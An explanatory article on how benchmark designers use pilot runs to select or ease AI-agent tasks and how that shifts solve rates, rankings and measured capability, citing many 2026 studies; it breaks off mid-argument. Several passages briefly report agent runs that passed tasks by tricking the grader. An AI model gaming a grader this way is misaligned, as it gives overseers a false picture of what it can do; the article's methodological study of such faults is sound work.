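# Choosing easier benchmark tasks from pilot runs, and what it does to measured capability

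## Solve rates, pilot runs and the reason for making tasks easier

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether a model has completed each one. Before the main measurement, designers often run a few models on candidate tasks. If the models almost never complete the harder tasks, the designers may keep only the easier ones or write easier versions. This is often sensible, but it changes what the final scores mean. That matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

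In an invented example, a designer writes ten tasks for AI agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Each task has a hard version and an easy one, which might come with a hint or smaller input files. In the pilot, two models attempt every version five times, making 100 attempts at the hard versions and 100 at the easy ones. The models succeed in 2% of the hard attempts and 45% of the easy ones.

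Suppose the designer wants to know whether a new search tool helps agents, and that, in this invented example, it doubles the odds of success on every attempt. On the hard versions, the success rate rises from 2% to about 4%, or two extra successes in 100 attempts. On the easy versions, it rises from 45% to about 62%, or 17 extra. With 100 independent attempts with the tool and 100 without, the gap on the hard versions is about 0.8 standard errors (the standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance), which is too small to distinguish from chance. On the easy versions, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The tool has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but the designer would probably detect it only with the easy set.

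Success rates on real benchmarks can fall just as steeply as tasks get harder. *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of creative problem solving for robots, has five difficulty levels. The robot-control models succeeded 47.1% of the time at level 1, 9.2% at level 2 and 1.7% at level 3, and never at level 5. The levels contain different tasks rather than versions of the same task, but a designer who saw the results for the three hardest levels would be just as tempted to choose easier tasks.

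### Terms

A *task* is a job with its instructions, starting conditions and grading rule. A *task variant* is a version of a task whose difficulty the designer has changed, for example with hints, fewer steps or smaller inputs, so the invented benchmark has ten tasks and twenty variants. A *run*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt by a model, including all its actions and its final result. An attempt that stops before finishing the task still counts as a run. For example, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), which describes a test kit for small coding agents, scores a run as not solved if it ends without a code change or hits a limit.

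A *seed* is a number that fixes some of the randomness in a run or a task, such as where the objects lie in a simulated room. Many people also use the word loosely for one repeated run. A seed seldom fixes all the randomness. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI-evaluation bodies, warns that factors such as how a provider batches requests make a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove random choice between words.

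The *solve rate* is the share of runs on a task that succeed. It estimates the *true solve rate*, the probability that a run succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the true rate as ρ and the observed one as p = C/N, for C successes in N runs. The variance of p is ρ(1 − ρ)/N, so two tasks with the same ρ can easily have different solve rates after a few runs. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that ρ depends on the agent and grader as well as the task, so when one model finds a task hard, another may solve it routinely.

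Many papers on agents also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs on a task succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this metric to the paper on OpenAI's Codex model. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries.

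A *pilot run* takes place while the benchmark is still being built, and the *pilot panel* is the group of models whose pilot runs are used to decide which tasks or variants to keep. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of web agents, ran five models five times each on 381 tasks from the WebArena benchmark. It classified 158 tasks as hard, 209 as medium and only 14 as easy, because "easy" required every model to succeed in every run. The study was looking for hard tasks, but the same procedure can be used to select easy ones. Different models seldom agreed on which tasks were easy, which suggests that the choice of models for a panel matters.

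A *fresh run* is one made after the tasks were chosen that played no part in choosing them. The robot experiments in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) show why the term is needed. The researchers wanted to disturb a controller, GPT-6 Astra, in situations that it normally handled, so they took eight layouts of a pick-up task that it had solved. Its undisturbed score was 8 out of 8 on those layouts, compared with 42 out of 50 under the official protocol for the same task. The eight layouts are a fine starting point for the disturbance experiment, but the perfect score is worthless as an estimate of how well the controller picks things up, because the layouts were chosen from those it had solved.

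Finally, the *target population* is the full range of tasks that a score is meant to describe, such as all the repairs that programmers might hand to a coding agent. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on one measure but not the other. Running the same tasks more times can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but, as Milletarì and Kundu stress, it cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

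### Floor and ceiling

Scores are at the *floor* when nearly every run fails and at the *ceiling* when nearly every run succeeds. In either case, they can't be used to distinguish between models. If six models each make 100 runs and all score between 0 and 2%, no model has more than two successes, and one lucky run can change the ranking. A better prompt or a new tool also won't raise the score unless it helps some runs reach a full solution, so an agent that used to fail at the second step and now fails at the ninth still scores zero.

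Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gives a small, clean example from both ends of the solve-rate range. Huang switched off individual components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and checked whether performance fell. The intact model scored 0.0% on simple sums, so its accuracy could not fall. It scored 99.5% on a word-copying exercise, where a large loss would have shown but a smaller one could have left every answer unchanged. The probability the model assigned to the right answer did change on both exercises.

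So the grading causes part of the floor. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests agents on projects from remote work, is a larger example. In October 2025 the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects to a human standard, yet relative ratings of the agents' work put newer models mostly above older ones. A designer who finds a floor can therefore grade more finely instead of making the tasks easier. But finer grades measure progress towards finishing a job, and somebody who wants the job done may not care how close the agent came.

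The floor also depends on which model is tested. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) ran eight models once each on the same 100 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 20, Kimi-K3 six, Grok 4.6 four, and the other five models two or three each. These results are decent evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol leads, but almost no evidence of how the other seven rank.

Nguyen ran an unchanged coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks in every run and 83 in none, so results varied on only 35. Nearly two thirds of the runs therefore went to floor tasks, which produced no successes. A task that two similar agents both always fail adds neither a difference nor any noise to a comparison between them, so the main drawback of floor tasks is the runs they use up. Some of the 83 may still be solvable, since a task with a true solve rate of 10% goes unsolved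 in eight runs 43% of the time.

Some tasks that no agent solves may be broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) audited 125 tasks that no agent had legitimately passed during the production of a benchmark of command-line work. Only 78 passed the audit. In 14 of the others, the task author's own reference solution failed. In 8, technical breakdowns accounted for at least half of the failures, 4 could be passed only by tricking the grader, and for 21 the records did not establish that a solution existed. All 18 attempts at one task failed because the infrastructure crashed before the agent had done any real work. Making such a task easier would not fix the problem. Even the 78 are only candidates for real difficulty, because for most of them the evidence that they can be solved is a single successful run of the reference solution.

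At the other end, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when differences in its scores can no longer separate models of different capability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a systematic study of saturation, found that scores near the ceiling often fail to distinguish models in ways that matter for applications. A pilot score of 45% is well below the ceiling, but as models improve, the easy set will saturate before the hard one.

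### What the score is for

NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide why they are measuring before anything else, because the purpose shapes every later decision. They may need to measure an absolute level of capability, compare models, detect the effect of a change such as a new tool, or get warning that some capability is near. An easier set of tasks can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

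The easy set is usually the wrong choice for measuring an absolute level of capability. If real jobs resemble the hard versions, agents' solve rate on those jobs is roughly 2%, and the 45% measures how they do when given a hint. The hard set is still useful for showing that none of the models can do the work, even though it can't be used to compare them.

For comparing models, the easier variant has the advantage. Under a standard model from test theory, the information that one run gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.0196 at 2% and 0.2475 at 45%, so one run on an easy variant gives as much information as nearly thirteen on a hard one, provided that both test the same ability. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) applies this idea by testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved 30 to 70% of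 the time. On benchmarks with enough tasks in that range, this rule cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and largely preserved the rankings. Absolute scores were much harder to predict from a subset of tasks. With the best selection method in each test, the rank correlation with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while R², which measures how well the subset predicts full scores (1 is perfect), fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. Ndzomga's rule discards very easy tasks as well as very hard ones and rewrites none of them, so the results support choosing tasks of medium difficulty but don't show whether a task with a hint still tests the same ability.

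The same arithmetic applies to detecting the effect of a change, such as the search tool in the invented case. This can go wrong if the hint already provides the help the tool was meant to give, because the easy set then hides a real benefit.

Choosing between easy and hard tasks is difficult when the purpose is early warning. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "early warning evaluations" to judge how close a model is to a capability that could enable severe harm, and sets "alert thresholds" meant to be reached before the model has that capability. A task set so hard that models score zero gives little warning, because the score stays at zero until the model more or less has the capability. Even zero successes in 100 independent runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true solve rate of almost 3%. Scores on an easier set start to rise earlier, but to use them as a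 warning, the designer has to know what score on the easy set tends to come before success on the hard versions. A pilot in which hardly any hard runs succeed can't show that.

The choice between the sets matters because tasks differ so much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, ran nine combinations of model and scaffold (the software through which a model acts) on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and differences between models accounted for 2.65%. The models' share would be larger if their abilities varied more, but among models of similar strength, changing the tasks can easily affect a score more than changing the model.

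A designer who adopts the easy set can expect the results to shift for three reasons. First, the designer will have selected some variants because a few lucky or unlucky pilot runs made them look suitable. Second, changing the mix of tasks alters the scores even when the designer knows every true solve rate exactly, which is called a composition effect. Third, a set built around what the pilot models could and could not do may favour or handicap those models in the final ranking.

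## How designers use pilot runs to choose tasks and variants

Designers choose the final tasks from pilot results using a selection rule, even if they never write it down. As before, C successes in N runs give an observed solve rate p, and ρ is the true solve rate. The worked probabilities are illustrative and assume independent runs.

### Five selection rules

The simplest rule keeps every task that a reference model has solved at least once.

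`keep the task if C ≥ 1`

A designer needs only one run per task to apply the rule of keeping tasks that the reference model solves at least once. A task with a true solve rate of ρ has a probability of 1 − (1 − ρ)^N of being kept after N runs, so after a single run a task with a solve rate of 90% has a 90% chance and one with a rate of 10% has a 10% chance. The resulting set therefore favours tasks that the reference model solves often. More runs let in more of the harder tasks, but it takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of keeping a task with a 10% solve rate.

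*SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark of planning and recovery for simulated robots, uses a strict pilot filter. A "teacher" agent attempts each candidate task in both of the benchmark's modes, and the designers keep only the tasks it completes in both. They do this to guarantee that every task can be done through the interface the tested agents use, but the rule also removes any solvable task that the teacher happened to fail in either mode.

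*AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into the proof language Lean, used past successes for the narrower purpose of measuring how much results vary between runs. Repeating the whole benchmark was too expensive, so it drew a panel of 72 problems from those that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash had already solved, fixed the panel before making any new runs, and then ran each model on it three times. It applies the results only to the panel.

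A second rule keeps tasks whose solve rate lies in a window.

`keep the task if a ≤ p ≤ b`

This rule underlies the 30 to 70% band that Ndzomga proposed. Ndzomga considers five to ten past agent runs enough for a first estimate, because the band is wide and mistakes near its edges do little harm. With ten runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% lands in the band 89% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% lands there 32% of the time. With five runs, only two or three successes put a task in the band, so the 50% task lands there just 62.5% of the time. The selected set is mostly medium tasks, with a few harder and easier ones included by chance. On some benchmarks, few tasks qualify. In SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, fewer than 5 of the 65 tasks fell in the band. Ndzomga advises against using the rule when under 10% of tasks fall in the band.

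When the pilot runs come from several models, a medium solve rate can mean two different things. *ChartAct* (2026), a benchmark on understanding dynamic charts, recorded whether each of eight pilot models solved each of 1,440 cases, and counted the successes per case. A case solved by four of the eight may separate the models perfectly, because four would always solve it and four never would, or not at all, because all eight would solve it half the time. One result per model isn't enough to tell which. *ChartAct* used its counts to pick a smaller subset that preserves the full set's pattern of results and its mix of chart types, so a pilot can also help shrink a benchmark without deliberately making it easier.

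The other three rules choose between variants of the same task. One of them takes the hardest variant that reaches a minimum rate m.

`choose the hardest variant v with p(v) ≥ m`

The designer has to rank the variants by difficulty beforehand and make enough runs to distinguish the minimum solve rate, m, from a rate near zero. In the invented benchmark of ten tasks, each version received ten pilot runs, and the hard versions had a solve rate of about 2%. If m is 20%, a hard version needs two successes, which happens 1.6% of the time, so the designer will almost certainly switch to the easy version of any given task. If m is 10%, one success is enough, which happens 18% of the time, so the designer will keep about two of the ten hard versions by luck. This rule preserves as much difficulty as the minimum allows, and the chosen variants often have solve rates close to that minimum.

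It is simpler still to take the variant with the highest rate.

`choose the variant v with the largest p(v)`

Keeping the variant that the models solve most often always produces a choice, even when every variant is at the floor, and it needs no threshold. But it pushes the set towards the ceiling, since it favours a variant that the models solve every time over a more informative one that they solve half the time. It also takes many runs to tell apart two variants with similar solve rates. If their true rates are 45% and 60% and each gets five runs, the harder one scores higher 21% of the time and the two tie 22% of the time. Nguyen met the same problem when testing rebuilt coding agents. Four of them solved 3, 7, 6 and 6 of 15 pilot tasks, and the one that solved 7 then did worse than the unmodified agent in the next round. Nguyen had used the pilots only to find builds that didn't work,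 and 15 runs are enough for little else.

Finally, a designer can adjust the difficulty until the solve rate reaches a target.

```
repeat:
    make N runs at difficulty d
    if p < target − tolerance: make d easier
    if p > target + tolerance: make d harder
until p is within the tolerance
```

Each pass takes N runs, and the number of passes isn't known in advance. With ten runs per pass and a target of 50%, give or take 10 points, a variant with a true rate of 50% meets the target 66% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% meets it 34% of the time. Because the loop stops at the first variant that meets the target, a designer who tries many variants can easily stop on one that met it by chance. The rule tends to keep variants near the target, but only for the models in the pilot.

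Some systems outside benchmarking automate this loop. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a method for developing models in which a language model also writes the tasks. When a family of tasks is too difficult, the language model is prompted to write a related but significantly easier one. *DAEDALUS* (2026), in which agents build up a memory by practising on tasks they generate themselves, uses a more careful prompt, which calls for a small change that keeps the task the same in spirit. The prompt forbids naming the relevant records or spelling out the steps, since "that deletes the work instead of easing it", and recommends reducing the amount of material to check or removing one requirement. Both systems produce practice material, so a badly chosen task does less harm than it would in a benchmark.

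### Choosing solved tasks so that a fall can show

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested whether coding agents get worse at repairing a program when its code is rewritten to look different but do the same thing, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. They drew tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues, and SWE-bench Pro, which has 731. Their compute budget allowed only 54 tasks, and they chose ones that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved.

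For SWE-bench Verified, the designers didn't need their own pilot runs because the official leaderboard results showed which tasks Claude had solved. They grouped those tasks by repository and difficulty and drew one from each group, for a total of 28. Grouping kept a spread of difficulty in the set, but the set has no tasks from any combination of repository and difficulty in which Claude had solved nothing.

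SWE-bench Pro had no official results for individual tasks, so Mahmud and colleagues sampled the same number of tasks from each repository and ran Claude on them. They then drew 26 of the tasks that Claude passed, using only repositories with at least one Python file that their rewriting tool could handle.

They say they chose solved tasks because a fall in performance can't be measured when the solve rate is already at zero. A task that no agent solved would also have been expensive, since the design called for 40 runs per task from each of eight agents. The selection kept average solve rates well above zero, at between 76% and 89% on the original code, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. The largest average fall after the code was rewritten was 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

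Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may raise Claude's baseline, but reply that their findings concern changes in the solve rate rather than its absolute level. This answers only part of the objection, because the size of a change also depends on the tasks. If an agent rarely solves a task, its solve rate on that task cannot fall much. The average fall on 54 tasks that Claude could solve may therefore differ from the average fall on all 1,231. Their confidence intervals also apply only to the chosen tasks, since they cover the variation between runs but not the uncertainty from choosing those tasks rather than others.

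By contrast, an experiment that looks for gains needs tasks that leave room for improvement. *Instruction Agent* (2025) presents an agent that operates a computer using a plan taken from a human demonstration. Since the plan gives the agent an obvious advantage, its designers saw no point in testing it on tasks that other agents could already do. They identified 130 of the 369 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark that three leading open-source agents had all failed (C = 0 in the notation above), then drew 20 of them at random.

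### Building tasks to a chosen difficulty

Few published accounts clearly describe designers replacing a hard version of a task with an easy one after a pilot. The closest is *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 105 tasks in which agents repair software while operating it through its screen. A language model drafts each task, people review it, and automatic checks confirm that the broken program fails the tests and a reference repair passes them. Agents attempt the task only after these steps.

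When an agent fails, reviewers check its screenshots, actions and code changes to find the step where it went wrong. If the instructions were ambiguous or the grader was defective, the designers correct the task. If the agent made the mistake, the language model writes a simpler variant that isolates the difficult step. If the agent succeeds, the model writes a harder variant. Each new variant changes one declared demand, such as how deeply objects are nested in a drawing program, and goes through all the reviews and checks again.

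Looking for the cause of a failure before easing the task is sensible, because 47 of the 125 unsolved command-line tasks failed Lue Chee Lip and colleagues' audit. Wang and colleagues also differ from the designer in the invented example by using the easier version to extend a "ladder" of related tasks, which can include harder versions too, to see where performance starts to fall. The drawback is that related tasks overlap in what they test. Nine of the 20 mobile tasks belong to a single family of scheduling problems, so an agent good at that kind of problem could do well on almost half of the mobile tasks.

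*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn to write "skills", which are documents explaining how to do a particular kind of job. Each of its 20 tasks comes in several instances with different inputs, and every instance has to be hard in one condition and feasible in another.

`p without the skill ≤ 0.5 in 10 runs, and C with the skill ≥ 1`

For the second condition, the agent uses a skill written by a person, and the designers may switch to a stronger model. The first condition allows the agent to succeed without the skill in up to half of its runs. But every instance of a task must qualify, and 17 of the 20 tasks have five or six instances, so the rule is stricter than it looks. If the agent's true success rate without the skill is 50% on each of five instances, the chance that all five qualify on the first attempt is only 9%.

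Zhong and colleagues adapted 17 of the tasks by hand from an earlier benchmark to fit these conditions. In the main experiment, the agent solved 10% of instances without skills and 74.5% with the human-written ones. Skills clearly help on these tasks, but the gap is this large partly because the researchers rejected tasks that the agent could do well without help.

Both of these methods tie a task's difficulty to the models that attempted it. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, instead calibrate difficulty with simple search algorithms a few lines long. Their tasks give a model a limited number of queries to find a good solution in a hidden environment, such as the highest point on an unseen curve, the best node in a tree or the assignment of true and false values that satisfies the most conditions. They make these tasks harder by narrowing the peak, adding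 misleading branches to the tree or putting more variables into the most important condition. A random guess satisfies a condition on k variables with probability 2^(−k), so each extra variable halves the chance.

JafariRaviz and colleagues produced a range of settings, with lower rewards for the algorithms on the harder ones, but didn't state a target rate. Running such an algorithm takes very little compute, so a designer can measure its performance as precisely as needed, and the choice of settings isn't tailored to any of the language models under test. However, tasks that are equally hard for an algorithm may not be equally hard for a model, and which task is harder can differ between models. In the main experiment, with 36 queries, the algorithms earned 94% of the maximum reward on both the curve and the tree. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, earned 85% on the curve and 58% on the tree,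 while the much smaller Qwen3-4B earned 20% on the curve and 75% on the tree.

### Why other designers choose harder tasks

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, had the opposite problem from the designer in the invented example. Frontier models scored so high on their 599 candidate tasks, set in simulated companies they call worlds, that there was little room to separate the models. To keep the hardest worlds, they considered only those with at least 16 approved tasks and took the 16 hardest tasks in each. They ranked the worlds by the average score of three filter models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on those tasks. The 160 tasks from the ten lowest-scoring worlds became the benchmark, and the eleventh world supplied ten public practice tasks.

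The score they used for this is the share of grading criteria that a model's answer meets, so the rule doesn't depend on whether a model solved the whole task. Because this score gives credit for partial success, Benchek and colleagues could choose very hard tasks and still distinguish between models. On the finished benchmark, no model got more than 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once in eight runs, and for 58% of tasks, no model did so in any run. But the share of criteria met ranged from 24.4% to 56.4% across nine models, and 34 of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant.

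Eight of the nine models scored higher on the practice tasks, which came from the world that narrowly missed selection, than on the benchmark, although ten tasks are too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably. Benchek and colleagues also warn that scores may be artificially low for the models used to filter tasks and for related models.

Selection for difficulty can be much milder. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks for agents, ran several frontier agents on its candidate tasks and dropped a category only if every agent passed every task in it. A task that every agent passed could stay if some agent failed another task in the same category. This removes categories where scores are already at the ceiling and leaves the mix of remaining tasks mostly unchanged.

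*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on improving agent benchmarks, warns against making every task too easy or every task too hard. Which problem is worse depends on what the tasks are for. A public leaderboard has to remain useful for models that don't exist yet, so tasks that no model can solve today are worth including. Mahmud and colleagues were comparing four existing models in a single experiment, so a task that none of the four could solve would have wasted runs.

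Finer grading also lets designers keep unsolved tasks. In *Multi-step SWE*, nine frontier models left 38 of the 69 tasks unsolved after four runs each. The benchmark keeps those tasks and reports both the solve rate and the share of steps that agents passed. This preserves the original mix of tasks but works only if a task divides into steps that can be graded separately.

### What reports leave out

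Designers who drop tasks for being too hard often say little about how they did it. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of why agents fail, describes a benchmark of 34 everyday coding tasks. Its designers checked that an agent could at least partly solve each task and left out those that were "overly difficult or completely unsolvable". Their description of the selection omits the agent's name, the number of runs, the standard for partial success and the number of tasks rejected.

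These details matter because "solvable" can describe very different sets of tasks. If it means that an agent succeeded in its only run, a task that the agent solves 5% of the time has a 5% chance of being included. If it means at least one success in 20 runs, the chance is 64%. The number of rejected tasks matters just as much, because 34 tasks chosen from 40 probably still resemble the original collection, but 34 chosen from 400 may not.

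Even the more careful accounts leave out details. Mahmud and colleagues name their reference model and their rule, but for the SWE-bench Pro selection they don't report how many candidates Claude attempted or how many runs it made on each. Wang and colleagues describe their review of failures in detail, but they don't name the trial agents or give the number of trials or a solve rate at which they would write an easier variant. Benchek and colleagues provide the most complete record of the three, stating the size of the candidate pool, the filter models and the cut-off.

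A full report of a small pilot can be short. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a paper on trustworthy scoring in agent training, includes a hard task about replacing an access key. In the pilot, three Claude models attempted the task twice each, and one of the six runs passed. The pilot showed that the instructions were unclear about which files could hold the new key, so the designers reworded them and made six more runs, of which three passed. These are too few runs to show whether the new wording made the task easier. The paper gives the result for each model and version in a short table and leaves all 12 runs out of its headline comparison.

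## What an easier variant still measures

Designers who replace a hard task with an easier version usually hope it tests the same ability at a level where models sometimes succeed. Whether it does depends on what made the task hard and what the designer changed. In a hard task, a model may have to find the relevant facts, plan the steps, carry them all out correctly and finish before time runs out. Each common way of easing a task removes or weakens some of these requirements and leaves others in place.

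| Change | What the model no longer has to do | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Find a key fact for itself | Use the fact to do the work |
| Subtasks | Work out the steps and their order | Complete each step |
| Partial solution | Think of an approach | Understand the supplied work and finish it |
| Smaller inputs | Stay accurate over many items | Apply the method to a few items |
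| Looser success criteria | Reach the full standard | Meet the remaining requirements |
| More time or steps | Work efficiently and set priorities | Find and carry out a solution |

### Measured differences between easy and hard versions

Hints can change results a great deal. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on two stages of a simulated cyber attack, breaking into web applications and then spreading through an internal network. At the hardest of three levels, a system received only a starting address. At the middle level it received the locations of the weaknesses or a map of the network, and at the easiest it received descriptions of the weaknesses themselves. Each system made three runs per task with a fixed limit on steps. The best one, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with more concrete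 hints. On the internal networks, its rate rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

On the web tasks, telling the systems where to look raised success rates by as much as 21.8 percentage points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the search. GPT-5.5's results also suggest this, since it found 35% of the weaknesses two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. A benchmark with only the hinted versions would no longer measure the search, where the systems had the most trouble.

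Extra attempts helped GPT-5.5 almost as much as hints did. Without hints, it solved 28.2% of the web tasks and 43.9% of the network tasks in at least one of its three runs. So some of its failures in a single run are on tasks it can solve, but not consistently.

The effect of a hint also depends on the model. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) asked models to direct two simulated workers in Cairo who bought parts and assembled desk lamps. A one-page hint explained where to buy the parts and who could wire them. It raised GPT-6.1 Sol's average from 1.0 lamp to 9.2 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 2.2 to 4.6, which reversed their order. Ahmed and Khalil had revised the hint in response to Sol's mistakes, so it may suit Sol better. The samples were small: five seeds, with one run per seed for Sol and three for Opus.

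Subtasks have had less consistent effects. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 tasks from security competitions, most of them too hard for the models of the time, and wrote a series of questions leading up to each final answer. They ran eight models on each task, once with the questions and once without. With the questions, four models got more final answers right, three got fewer and one got the same number. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain changes of this size.

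The questions were more useful for partial credit. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks but answered 46.8% of the questions, averaged over tasks. This gave Zhang and colleagues some information about models that solved few tasks.

Giving agents a partial solution can change what a task measures. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a program that people later improved. Optional hints describe the improvement in forms ranging from pseudocode to a short paper. Zhao and colleagues classify the task as optimisation without hints and reproduction with them. A high score with hints would show that an agent can implement a known idea, but not that it can find one. Even with detailed hints, the agents struggled to match the human speed-ups.

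A very generous hint may also make little difference. *InData* (2025) tests whether models can analyse data using a restricted set of tools. Giving gpt-oss-120b the correct Python program and five sample rows of data raised its score on hard questions only from 69.6% to 74.9%. The hint probably helped so little because the benchmark includes only questions that at least four of five models could solve by writing Python. Models could mostly write the program already, and they still had the harder job of getting the answer with the tools.

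The effect of smaller inputs is clearest in ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in business software. In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) generated the tasks from adjustable settings. Harder tasks have larger orders, tighter supplies, more factory work and more goals to balance. Coding agents solved 70.5% of the easy tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5), but only 22.3% of the hard ones. The rate fell from 46.5% to 7.7% for agents that worked through a browser, and from 56.0% to 9.5% for those that worked from screenshots. Several settings change together, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall comes from size alone, but measures of scale and structure correlated most strongly with failure.

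A smaller task can test the same skill as a larger one but require much less consistency. The grader makes about 56 checks on an average easy task and 123 on a hard one. If an agent got each check right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 56 checks in 57% of runs, but all 123 in only 29%.

Designers can also keep the task the same and accept a lower standard. Across all difficulty levels in ERP-Bench, agents met every hard constraint in 25.9% of runs but found the best possible plan in 17.4%. Accepting any plan that meets the constraints would raise the score by 8.5 percentage points. The gap can be much larger when the looser standard ignores most of what a user needs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Research Update* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of software issues. METR's reviewers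 examined a subset of the model's changes by hand and found that none was ready to merge as it stood.

More time helps most when an agent is slow or wastes effort. Liu and colleagues found that their systems spent many steps on computers with no exploitable weakness, so a higher limit might have raised their scores while hiding how poorly they prioritized. More time would help less when an agent gives up early. In 11 of its 15 runs of *Memphis* without the hint, Opus stopped looking for stands or lights while it could still have bought more.

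### Why a low pilot rate does not show that a task is too hard

All of these changes assume that agents failed the hard version because it was hard, but a faulty task can also have a low solve rate. To separate hard tasks from faulty ones, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues audited 125 unsolved command-line tasks. They checked, in order, whether the task author's reference solution failed, whether technical breakdowns had caused at least half of the agents' failures, and whether saved evidence showed that a run had tricked the grader. A task that cleared all three checks still needed a recorded success by the reference solution. This left 78 tasks (62%) as candidates for real difficulty. Requiring at least two successes by the reference solution would have left only 25 (20%).

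Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also looked at 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark. Among those that agents had attempted, the average solve rate was 17% for tasks with unclear instructions, 18% for broken or erratic tasks, and 10% for tasks that were too hard or whose graders were too strict. A designer who sees a pilot solve rate of 15% can't tell which of these problems caused it. The categories are approximate, because a language model assigned each submission one main reason for rejection after reading the review discussion once.

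Faults can also remain after careful review. Three software engineers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

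In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only a particular implementation. In one case, they called a function by a name that was not in the instructions, which made many correct repairs fail. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the instructions. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

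Adding the missing function name to the instructions would repair the task, because guessing an arbitrary name was never part of the intended work. The solve rate would probably rise, so the new version might look like an easier variant with a hint. Giving the agent a smaller program to fix would leave the fault in place.

A successful pilot run doesn't prove that a task is sound either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model had learned details of the problems during training. OpenAI's follow-up, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete repairs can pass. A designer who keeps the tasks with the highest pilot success rates will tend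 to keep tasks like these.

A designer should therefore diagnose a failed version before replacing it, by running the reference solution several times, checking that an empty answer fails, and reading failed runs to see where they went wrong. If the task is sound, hints can help identify the obstacle. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a "hint ladder", in which researchers add information step by step while keeping the model, tools, grader and limits the same. If a small hint is enough, the agent may have lacked context rather than a deeper ability, but if it needs a lot of guidance, the difficulty is probably more fundamental. They haven't run this experiment, but *Memphis* is close to a ladder with one step. The large gain from its hint suggests that much of Sol's trouble came from not knowing where to buy parts and how to organise the work.

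### What failing or passing an easy version shows

Suppose the hard version is sound and the designer adopts an easier one anyway. Under certain conditions, results on the easy version put a limit on how well a model can do on the hard one. The argument has three premises:

1. The easy version makes no demand that the hard version doesn't also make.
2. A model meets these shared demands at least as often in the easy version as in the hard one.
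3. A run succeeds exactly when it meets all the demands of its version.

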